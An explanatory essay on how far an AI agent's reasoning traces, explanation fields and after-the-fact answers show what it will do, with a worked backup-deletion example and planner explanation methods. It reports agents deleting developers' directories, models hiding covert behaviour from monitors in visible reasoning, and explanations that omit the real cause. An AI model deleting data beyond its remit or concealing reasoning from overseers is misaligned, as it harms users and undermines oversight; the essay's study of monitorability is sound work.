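# Reasoning traces and explanation fields: what they reveal about what an AI agent will do

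## What the texts are, and four things "intent" can mean

Reasoning traces and explanation fields are texts that an AI agent writes about an action before the action runs. An agent here is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many set-ups hold an action back until a person or another program approves it. The approver can usually read some of this text, which looks much like a colleague's explanation of a decision. Whether it deserves the same trust depends on how the model produced it and what the approver wants to learn from it.

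### The backup folder

Suppose a company uses an agent to look after one of its servers. The company is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the agent to use and is responsible for what it does. An employee tells the agent to free disk space. The agent lists the folders, compares their sizes and proposes to delete a backup folder by making a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. In this case the tool is the command line and the input is a delete command with the folder's path. Nothing is deleted until the software around the model executes the call.

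The planner is the part of the system that chose this sequence (list, compare, delete). Some planners are programs that search through possible sequences of actions, but this one is a language model that also writes all the accompanying text. Before the call, it wrote a few paragraphs about which folders look safe to remove. These paragraphs are the reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought. The call itself has an explanation field, where the model must state why it proposes the action, and the model wrote "removes old files no longer needed". Another field is for a risk label, such as low, medium or high, and the model entered "low".

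Real systems keep these texts apart in similar ways. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two downloadable models whose message format has separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and answers to the user. Developers define the tools, so they can add an explanation field or a risk label as an input for the model to fill in. OpenAI also tells developers to strip the reasoning traces of earlier turns from a long conversation. If an employee asked in a later turn why the folder had to be removed, the model would therefore answer without access to its earlier reasoning.

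The example is less severe than some real cases. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reported that a developer wanted to clear space-consuming junk off a computer and the AI assistant deleted 700 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, which appears to cover the same incident, gives the immediate cause as a "fatal variable collision", a phrase that normally means two parts of a script used one variable name for different things. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that another developer lost a whole profile directory when the agent mistook it for a temporary backup.

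### One token at a time

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model turns every token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the vectors, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions in the text, and the numbers it passes on are called activations. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities, giving a token with score $z_i$ the probability $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

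This loop produces both the delete command and the phrase "removes old files no longer needed." The explanation is more text, continued in whatever way the model's training has made likely. No separate component records how the model arrived at the command and generates the explanation from that record.

It is also very little text compared with the computation behind it. Picking one of N equally likely items conveys log₂ N bits. The larger gpt-oss model has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so one token carries at most about 17.6 bits, and almost always less, because some tokens are likelier than others. The six short words of the explanation in the example, at one token each, carry at most about 106 bits. A risk label with three possible values carries at most 1.6 bits.

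Each of that model's 36 layers passes on 2,880 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, that is 46,080 bits, about 2,600 times what the token can hold. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) does the same calculation for a layer of 2,560 numbers and a token of 15 bits, and gets a ratio of about 2,700. Similar widths are still normal. The recent open models in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) have between 2,304 and 4,096 numbers per layer, and the widest in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) have 8,192.

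These ratios compare capacities, so they don't show that 99.9 per cent of the reasoning is lost. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls written reasoning a "lossy compression" of the underlying process, but cautions that high-dimensional states may also hold noise and spurious correlations. Traces can also be long. The smaller gpt-oss model averages more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition. Still, every token loses some information. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) attributes the loss to reducing the final vector to a single word, since the vector may have represented several plausible next steps and the word commits to one. For example, the agent's activations could have held a near tie between deleting the backup folder and emptying a cache, but someone reading the text would see only a confident decision to delete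 the folder.

The loss is less complete inside the model. Attention layers, which bring in information from earlier positions, store numbers computed for earlier tokens and use them when the model produces later ones. In Kimi-Linear, one of the models in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, some layers keep a 512-number summary and a 64-number key for this purpose. So a leaning towards deletion that arose while the model processed the list of folders can reach the tool call through these stored numbers without being written down.

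There is also reason to expect a reasoning trace to contain steps the model uses to reach its answer. One pass through the model's layers has a fixed depth, however hard the problem. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that written steps get around this limit, because the model can record a partial result and use it in later computation. If the agent has to total the sizes of forty folders and compare combinations of them, its later steps may well depend on the subtotals in the trace. A one-line explanation field has little room for such intermediate results, and if it comes after the command in the output, the model can't use it to choose that command.

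A trace can be accurate without being complete. Suppose it notes that the disk is 97 per cent full, that the backup folder is the largest and that its newest file is two years old. If those facts determined the model's decision to delete the folder, the trace explains the decision correctly, even though it omits nearly every number the model computed. A short account is misleading if it leaves out something that affected the decision, and we can't tell whether it does by counting bits.

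### Faithful and plausible

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the decision, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that their field kept confusing the two, although an explanation can easily have one property without the other. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes the prediction was based on that reason. Someone who reads "removes old files no longer needed" before approving a deletion is in much the same position.

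People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the answer, but the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers.

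They also thought an all-or-nothing standard was unworkable. An explanation only approximates the process it explains, so it loses information by definition, and a determined critic can always find some input where the two differ. They wanted faithfulness judged by degree instead, and the degree could vary between models, tasks and kinds of input. This standard is more practical for a deployer too, because an agent's explanations might be faithful enough to rely on for deleting temporary files but not for changing access rights.

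Whether a report is faithful is a separate question from whether it is true about the world. If the folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts, "no longer needed" is false, but it could still be a faithful report if the model treated the files as unneeded and chose the folder for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Othello, who is moved to kill Desdemona by an infidelity that never took place. A report can also be true but unfaithful, as when the folder really is obsolete but the model picked it for some other reason.

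A post hoc explanation is one that comes after the decision it explains. One example is the agent's reply, "Sorry, typo", in the case of the lost profile directory. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a longer kind, in which a separate text generator learns from human-written examples to explain another model's decisions. This training pushes the generator towards explanations like the ones people give, but it doesn't guarantee that they reflect how the model reached its decision. They may still be correct, since people's explanations often are.

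People produce such explanations about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The passers-by preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everybody denied it when the interviewers raised it. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, including "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the rate of the answers the experimenters hoped to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by citing the brand's fame or what their mothers used.

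Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer questions of this kind from general theories about what causes what, and choose a cause that sounds sensible. One of their studies supports this fairly well. Students read an extract from a novel, some with certain passages and some without, and the passages made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact. Students who had read the passages said they had heightened the impact, and students whose extract had left them out predicted almost exactly the same effect. Since both groups gave nearly the same answer, the first group was probably not relying on observation of their own reactions. On this account, people can still be right when the real cause is noticeable and sensible.

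The experiments have limits, most of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and position may have been only one cause among several. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the article's legacy mixed because, despite its fame, hardly anyone had continued its experiments. A recent philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the causes of a decision process differ from the process itself, so people who miss the causes may still introspect the process well. That argument may defend introspection, but it doesn't help someone approving a deletion, who needs to know the cause.

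In *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, Alona Fyshe contrasts people, who mostly say what they are thinking when they think out loud, with language models, which cannot be relied on to do so. This may be fair for thinking aloud in the middle of a task, but the stockings example suggests that people are much less reliable when explaining why they did something. A model that has learned from vast amounts of human explanation can certainly give a sensible-sounding cause. But the shoppers are only an analogy, and whether a given model leaves out the real cause has to be tested on that model.

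### Four senses of intent

People who review an agent's actions often say they want to know its intent, a word philosophers have long found hard to define. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins by dividing the subject into three parts: expressing an intention for the future, acting intentionally, and the intention in acting. She did not think these were unrelated meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats finding what unites them as the main task of a theory of intention. An approver has the more modest problem that an explanation such as "Removes old files no longer needed" could pass as an answer to any of four questions, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

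The narrowest question is what the agent is about to do, its *next action*. Once the tool call exists, the explanation is a poor guide to this, because the call is what will run. It is better to read the command, work out what any variables in the path stand for, and do a dry run that lists the files without touching them. If a variable collision did cause the 700-gigabyte deletion, even an accurate description of the plan would have given no warning of it. Text matters more when the call does not exist yet, as when an agent announces ten steps and asks for approval of them all. How far to trust the text then depends on how often the agent's announced steps have matched the ones it took.

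The *goal* is what the action serves. Deleting the backup folder could serve the goal of freeing space, but it could also serve the goal of clearing out anything old, or of finishing the job in as few steps as possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a way to tell such goals apart. On its first definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. If Alice wouldn't bother to water her plants when they were certain to grow anyway, then growth is what she intended by watering them. To test the agent on the server, one could attach a second disk so that there is plenty of space whatever the agent does. If it now leaves the folder alone, freeing space was the goal. If it still deletes the folder, it had another goal, either instead of freeing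 space or as well. When several outcomes jointly motivate an action and none would be enough alone, a refined version of the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that passes the test together.

This definition deliberately leaves out side effects. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, he does not intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes backups to free up space does not intend to leave the company unable to restore its data, but the company still can't restore it. So even if an agent truthfully states a harmless goal, that is weak grounds for approving its action.

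Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is also difficult. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural test agrees with the agent's own reasons if the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means that it adapts as well as possible to every change. Real agents fall short of that. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the smaller gpt-oss model steer through grid mazes to a goal square, and its moves got worse as the grids got larger and more cluttered. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. In those runs, the model reached the goal 98.9 per cent of the time but picked up the useless key 17 per cent of the time, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The key could be a second goal or a distraction, and the moves alone are not enough to tell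 which. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural evidence needs to be supplemented, and they use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information such as the goal's location from a model's activations.

Two agents with the same goal may pick the backup folder for different reasons. The *operative reason* is the factor that decided the choice, so changing it would change the action. It might be the folder's size, the age of its files, the word "old" in its name, or its place at the end of the list, as with the right-most stockings. A good reason for an action may not be the reason the agent acted. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a government taxes sugary drinks because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar ones, though the tax would help reduce child obesity.

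Evidence for an operative reason comes from changing one factor, keeping everything else fixed and running the agent again several times, because token choice is partly random. A tester could, for example, give the files recent dates, rename the folder or shuffle the list. If renaming the folder saves it but changing the dates does not, the name was the operative reason, and the phrase "old files" misled anyone who took it to be about the files' age. Either of two factors may have been enough alone, in which case changing one at a time makes both look irrelevant, so some runs have to change both together.

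The broadest question concerns *behaviour under changed circumstances*. Would the agent delete the folder if it held the only copy, if the employee had asked it to keep all backups, or if nobody were reviewing its actions? An operative reason is a factor present in the case at hand, but these circumstances may never have come up, and the trace may not mention them simply for that reason. They matter most to a deployer who wants to approve a whole class of actions in advance, such as every deletion with a low risk label. The agent may volunteer a general rule, such as never deleting a file without a second copy. That rule is a prediction, which the deployer can check by setting up the circumstances on a disposable copy of the server and watching what the agent does. Good behaviour in this test is not conclusive because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with the wrong goals could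 behave well when doing so serves those goals. This is a reason to make the test server look as much like the real one as possible.

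## Finding out which kind of text you have

The approval screen for the backup deletion might show a paragraph under the heading "Reasoning", a sentence addressed to the employee and the phrase "removes old files no longer needed". Another model may have written the paragraph, and the agent may have written the phrase after the command, even though all three texts read like the agent's account of its decision. An approver needs to know who or what wrote each text, when, and whether the command could have depended on it. The approver can find most of this in the provider's documentation and the agent's settings, without running an experiment.

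### Raw traces and summaries

A raw trace is the text a model writes before it acts, and the action can depend on any part of it. Deployers who run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can read the full trace. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host the gpt-oss models to return the raw trace unless a request excludes it, and says its own hosted models won't offer this for now. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as providers that also return raw traces.

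Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not return the raw reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to reasoning in its Claude models, says that no setting returns it, though customers can ask for a summary. On recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, customers who don't ask for one get an empty field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which they send back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, and Google's guide to its Gemini models describe a similar arrangement, also with a summary only on request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for hiding the trace. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) gives protecting intellectual property as another reason.

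A provider can also change what it returns from one model to the next. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. A deployer who upgraded might have kept the same "thinking" panel on the approval screen without noticing that it now showed a summary. Even specialists can miss the change, and *When the Chain Breaks* wrongly lists Claude Opus 4 among the models that return raw reasoning.

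The action cannot depend on the summary. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that does the reasoning never receives it. A summary is therefore evidence about the trace, and the trace is evidence about the decision, so information can be lost at either step. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but there is little independent evidence on this. Panfilov and colleagues found the hidden reasoning more detailed than the providers' summaries, but summaries are meant to be short, and the finding doesn't show whether the missing details matter. Suppose the agent's trace included the sentence "I can't confirm there is a second copy, but the folder is the largest". The summary "compared folder sizes and chose the largest" would be accurate, but it would omit what the approver needed to know, which is that the agent couldn't confirm there was a second copy.

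A model may have reasoned even if the summary panel is empty. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, OpenAI staff confirmed that the older o3 model sometimes left out the summary, particularly when the request included tools, as an agent's requests do. They said they had improved this for the GPT-5 models. OpenAI and Google both report how many reasoning tokens the model used, so a deployer can notice when a two-sentence summary covers 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

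### Text the agent writes for a reader

The agent's visible message usually comes after its hidden reasoning and before the tool call. Several recent Claude models write progress updates immediately before the calls they introduce. Anthropic describes these updates as notes for the person watching rather than as reasoning. The customer reads a summary of each update, while the model keeps the full version. OpenAI's models can write similar "commentary" messages before a call. The call can depend on any of these messages, but they may leave out things in the trace.

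*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared traces with visible answers in 12 open-weight models. Each question came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and Young examined 10,506 cases in which the model gave the answer the hint pointed to. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, the trace mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. The reverse happened in only 0.5 per cent. Both mentioned the hint in 32.4 per cent, and neither did in 11.8 per cent. The models varied widely. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the answer in 19.6 per cent of its cases, while none of the larger gpt-oss model's 819 answers mentioned the hint.

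Young found the mentions by searching for keywords. Some keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", could easily appear in a trace of several thousand tokens that never discusses the hint, which would inflate the gap. Paraphrases that the search missed could change the figure in either direction. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap is large and nearly all in one direction.

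Having an agent reason in its visible output is no drop-in substitute for hidden reasoning, according to *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, which compared the two in six models. Models that knew they were being watched concealed covert behaviour better in their visible reasoning than in their hidden reasoning. Several newer Claude models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in a reply. Handing the approval to a reviewer model doesn't solve the problem if that model sees only the visible text, which is the case for the reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

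A plan that the agent submits for approval comes before all its steps. It stays in the text the model reads, so every step can depend on it. But the agent also reads the result of each command as it goes along, and by the seventh step those results may matter more than the plan. If the agent planned to "remove duplicates, then check free space" and found no duplicates, the plan gives no indication of what it will delete instead. (When the planner is a search program, it can compute an explanation from the search itself, which a language model's plan does not offer.)

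Explanation fields are added by the deployer or a software framework. According to Baeldung, a tutorial site for programmers, the Java framework Spring AI adds fields such as "innerThought" and "confidence" to the inputs that the model has to fill in for a tool. When the call arrives, the framework removes these fields, stores them and passes only the real inputs to the tool. The delete tool would therefore run the same way whatever the explanation was. The deployer can also instruct the model to write a short block of reasons before each call. This works with almost any model, but nothing forces the model to comply.

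An explanation field matters more when the software forces the model to respond with a tool call. On the Claude models that accept this setting, the response starts with the call and contains no thinking block. The newest Claude models reject the setting. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, scored about 60 per cent on hard mathematics problems when it could reason in text first and 10 per cent under forced calls. When calls are forced, an explanation field is the only place where the agent can write any reasoning before the command, and the field has to come before the command to be useful.

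### Explanation first or command first

Here are two versions of the backup call. In the first, the model writes the explanation before the command:

```json
{
  "explanation": "removes old files no longer needed",
  "risk": "low",
  "command": "rm -r /srv/backup"
}
```

In the second, it writes the command first:

```json
{
  "command": "rm -r /srv/backup",
  "risk": "low",
  "explanation": "removes old files no longer needed"
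}
```

Leave the risk label aside for a moment, and let $x$ be everything the model has read before it starts the call, $e$ the explanation and $a$ the action, here the command. With the explanation first, the model produces the pair with probability

$$p(e \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, e)$$

and with the action first, with probability

$$p(a \mid x)\,p(e \mid x, a).$$

In the action-first version, the term that produces the command does not include $e$. The model writes the command before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused it. Replacing the explanation with nonsense would not change the command.

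In the explanation-first version, $e$ is among the inputs to the command, so it could have made a difference, but it need not have. Suppose the model deletes the folder in 95 of 100 runs after writing "removes old files no longer needed". If it would also delete the folder in 95 of 100 runs after the words "holds the only copy of last year's accounts", then $p(a \mid x, e)$ is the same for both explanations and the text made no difference. If it would delete the folder in only 5 of 100 runs after the second explanation, the text matters a great deal. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) write the same product for self-driving models that reason before they steer, and point out that such a model can write a perfectly consistent trace and still compute the action by a route that bypasses it.

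To find out whether a system writes the explanation or the command first, the deployer has to look at the order in which the model generated the text. The deployer should check the raw output, because software that parses JSON may rearrange the fields, and a viewer that sorts them alphabetically will always put "command" above "explanation". The order can't be inferred from how often particular explanations and commands appear together, because any joint distribution of the two can be split up in both ways. For example, a log in which "old files" always goes with a deletion is compatible with either order.

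Hidden reasoning complicates the picture. If the model writes a trace $t$ before the call, the explanation-first version becomes

$$p(t \mid x)\,p(e \mid x, t)\,p(a \mid x, t, e).$$

Even when the explanation comes first in the JSON, the model writes it after the trace, which may already have named the folder to delete. An explanation that comes after the command cannot have caused it, but may still be faithful, because it can repeat a reason from the trace that did cause the command.

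A trailing field can also matter in other ways. The instruction to fill it in is part of $x$, so the model has read it before it writes the command. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, showed that such instructions can change a model's answers. When Lin put correct category definitions in the main prompt and wrong ones in the description of the output field, the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5 to 7.1 per cent, although GPT-4.1 lost only about 3 points. Lin tested definitions of labels, not requests for reasons, but it would be unwise to assume that describing the field as "say why this deletion is safe" has no effect on what the agent deletes. Once the agent has written an explanation for one deletion, its next command can also depend on that explanation.

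The argument also assumes a model that writes from left to right. Diffusion language models instead fill in a whole passage over several rounds. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), the diffusion model LLaDA-8B settled on its verdict within the first few rounds, well before it finished the justification, even when the justification came first on the page.

### What changing the order does

Nearly all the measurements concern labels, scores and answers rather than commands, so they apply most directly to the risk label. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 rated flawed dialogues using the same JSON fields in two orders. Its average score was 5.34 when it gave reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, although the reasons were similar. Someone who read only the reasons would have had little idea which score went with them, though the experiment doesn't show which scores were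 better.

Other results show that writing the reasoning first improves accuracy. Lin had models sort 48 workplace messages into categories with invented names, then added a required reasoning field before the label. Accuracy rose from 77.1 to 97.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 53.8 to 77.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 81.7 to 99.2 even with its own hidden reasoning switched on, so the field did more than repeat that reasoning. Lin did not test putting the field after the label, though. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) did test order, and found that asking for the conclusion first eliminated the benefit of a prompt designed to structure the model's reasoning.

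For simpler verdicts, it hardly matters whether the justification comes before or after the verdict. In the fact-checking tests of *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, putting the justification first raised Llama 3.1's score from 69.7 to 72.5 per cent and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5 to 88.0. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) studied models that reason before they label a text as harmful or harmless. Regenerating the reasoning changed the majority verdict on only about 5 per cent of inputs, and the paper concludes that the verdict was fixed before the reasoning began. That may be right, but a model will often produce the same argument when its reasoning is regenerated, and then the verdict would stay the same even if it depended entirely on the reasoning.

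Putting the reasons first can also lower accuracy. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) trained models to predict diseases from patient records. With the same rationale text, accuracy dropped when the models learned to write the rationale before the label and recovered when they learned to write the label first. The likely cause is that the training rationales were produced with access to the correct label. In use, the model had to write its own rationale without the label and then base its prediction on that rationale. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier work on trained classifiers and also finds that the evidence favours putting the label first.

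Some designers choose that order on purpose. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which has models grade answers, includes a prompt that instructs the model to give its verdict before the explanation. A deployer with a general-purpose agent has some reason to prefer the explanation first, at least when the choice requires some reasoning. The order can change what the agent does, so test results from one order may not hold for the other.

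### Asking afterwards

If the employee asks "why did you do that?" after the folder is gone, the model computes its answer anew, starting from the record of the conversation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this new computation uses the representation that drove the decision. The model could infer a likely reason from the command alone, as an outsider would.

How much of its earlier reasoning a model can see depends on the system. The gpt-oss instructions are to drop old traces, and OpenAI's hosted service likewise discards reasoning between turns. Recent Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and its predecessors keep only the reasoning from the current turn. Switching models can also remove earlier reasoning, as happens if the agent ran on Claude Fable 5.1 and the employee puts the question to Opus 5.5. A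 model that still has its old trace can consult it, which is better than guessing, but it may guess anyway.

A model can admit a mistake frankly without knowing why it made it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes six models that misjudged which text a teenager had written, learned the truth and then explained their mistakes. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical and began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it judged the texts blind. The paper takes this as a sign that such explanations are plausible text rather than a readout of the process. The results don't establish that, because a badly biased model could still describe its bias correctly. But a fluent confession was clearly no guide to how well a model had judged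 the texts, and an agent that apologises well for deleting a folder may be just as likely to do it again.

### What each text could show

| Text | Written by | Written when | Can the action depend on it? | What it could show at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | The agent's model | Before the action | Yes | Facts and steps that led to the choice |
| Provider's summary | A summariser; at Anthropic, a different model | From the trace, during or after the reasoning | No | The main points of the trace |
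| Visible message before a call | The agent's model, though Anthropic returns a summary of it | After any hidden reasoning, before the call | Yes | The next step and a reason that contributed to it |
| Plan for approval | The agent's model or a search program | Before the first step | Yes, alongside later results | The steps the agent was going to take when it wrote the plan |
| Explanation field before the command | The agent's model | After any hidden reasoning, before the command | Yes | A reason that helped to produce the command |
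| Explanation field after the command | The agent's model | After the command, before it runs | No | A correct report of a reason, but never the cause |
| Answer to "why did you do that?" | The agent's model, or whichever model has replaced it | After the action | No | A correct reconstruction, with the old trace to draw on if the system kept it |

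## Explanations from planners whose model can be inspected

Some agents plan with a search program instead of a language model. The program works from an explicit description of what is true now, what each action does and what the goal is. Researchers call this description the planner's model. A person can read the model line by line, and the program can take its explanations from the same lines it used to find the plan. This makes its explanations much easier to check than an explanation like "removes old files no longer needed".

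### How a classical planner finds a plan

In classical planning, the simplest form of this approach, a state is a set of facts, such as "the backup folder exists". Each action has a cost, preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one in which the goal holds. The planner searches for the plan with the lowest total cost.

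Suppose a planner of this kind looked after the company's server, and its model contained this entry:

```text
action:        delete the backup folder
cost:          1
precondition:  a second copy exists
effects:       the disk has free space
               the backup folder no longer exists
```

If the current state doesn't include a second copy, the plan can't start with the deletion. The search has to find an action that creates a copy, such as sending the folder to an archive, before it can add the deletion.

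Many planners use the A* search algorithm. For every state it reaches, A* adds the cost so far, $g$, to an estimate of the cost still to come, $h$, and it continues from the state with the lowest total, $f = g + h$. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete plan it selects has the lowest possible cost.

An employee who asks why the agent copies the folder first can get the answer "because deletion requires a second copy". One can test that answer by removing the precondition from the planner's model and running the search again. If the copying step disappears, the precondition was the reason for it. The same test on a language model takes many runs and a guess about what to change.

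Independent programs can also check the plan. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) points out that plan validators routinely confirm that a plan works. Confirming that no lower-cost plan exists is harder, because the plan contains nothing about the alternatives. The paper therefore has the planner produce a proof. The proof describes a set of pairs, each made up of a state and the cost of reaching it. It shows that the set contains the starting state at cost zero, that no action leads out of the set, and that the set contains no goal state with a lower cost than the plan. It follows that no lower-cost plan exists, and a separate proof checker can confirm this without relying on the planner.

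### Explaining a plan to someone with a different model

An explanation in the planner's own terms may not help a user whose model of the task is different. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, called such explanations a "soliloquy". In their example, a robot must tuck in its arm before it moves, or it may topple over. To a user who doesn't know this, the tucking looks like a wasted step. The explanation adds this one requirement to the user's model.

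Model reconciliation generalises this idea. The planner has its own model, $M$, and an estimate of the user's model of the same task, $U$. It has found a plan $\pi$ that is cheapest in $M$. It then looks for the smallest set of corrections $E$, all of them consistent with $M$, that makes the plan cheapest in the user's model too:

$$C(\pi, U + E) = C^*(U + E)$$

Here $C(\pi, U + E)$ is the plan's cost in the corrected model, and $C^*(U + E)$ is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A plan that can't run has infinite cost.

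Suppose the planner must send the copy of the backup folder to an archive in another city. It proposes to send it through the Madrid office. The employee doesn't know that the direct link and the Berlin link are down, or that the Oslo link has become faster. The costs are in minutes:

| Route | Employee's model | After learning that the direct link is down | After learning that the Berlin link is down too | Planner's model |
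|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Through Berlin | 20 | 20 | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Through Madrid | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Through Oslo | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

If the employee asks "why not the direct route?", the planner only has to say that the direct link is down. An answer about one alternative $\hat{\pi}$ only has to ensure that $C(\pi, U + E) < C(\hat{\pi}, U + E)$, which holds here because the Madrid route takes 25 minutes and the direct route doesn't work. But after that answer, the employee would expect the planner to use Berlin. The question "why Madrid?" is about every alternative, so the answer has to include both broken links. It can leave out the change in Oslo because Madrid is faster than Oslo in either model.

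An explanation that leaves out part of the planner's model can stop working when the user learns more. The robot in the 2017 example must also lower its torso before moving, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who learns about the torso requirement but not this side effect will think the plan is missing a step. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) therefore also defines a longer kind of explanation, which still holds whatever else the user learns about the planner's model. The two facts about the broken links already meet this standard.

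Finding the smallest explanation can be slow, since the planner has to solve a new planning problem for each set of corrections it tries. In block-stacking puzzles, the search took 2 to 19 seconds when the two models differed in three places, and 48 seconds to nearly two hours when they differed in ten. There may also be several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value some more than others even when they are logically equivalent.

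A bigger difficulty is that the planner needs an accurate model of what the user believes. The 2017 paper assumed that it had one. In an example from Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati's *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, a robot lacks information about four of its commander's beliefs, which leaves sixteen possible models. The robot can ask questions first, or it can give an explanation that works for all sixteen but includes some things the commander already knows. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) avoids guessing at the user's beliefs by treating the user's question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the employee asks "why not Oslo?", the planner searches again with Oslo required and reports that the transfer would take 30 minutes instead of 25.

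### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

A planner can also choose actions that need less explanation. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, separate three properties that researchers had often mixed up. Behaviour is *explicable* if it is close to what an observer would expect from an agent with a known goal. It is *legible* if it helps the observer tell which of several goals the agent has. It is *predictable* if an observer who knows the goal can tell what the agent will do next. An explicable plan can be unpredictable, for instance when the agent could take any of several equally good routes.

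Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, express all three measures as probabilities the observer assigns. Their main addition is a hypothesis meaning "something I haven't thought of", under which all behaviours are about equally likely. The less the observer has to fall back on this hypothesis to explain a behaviour, the more explicable the behaviour is.

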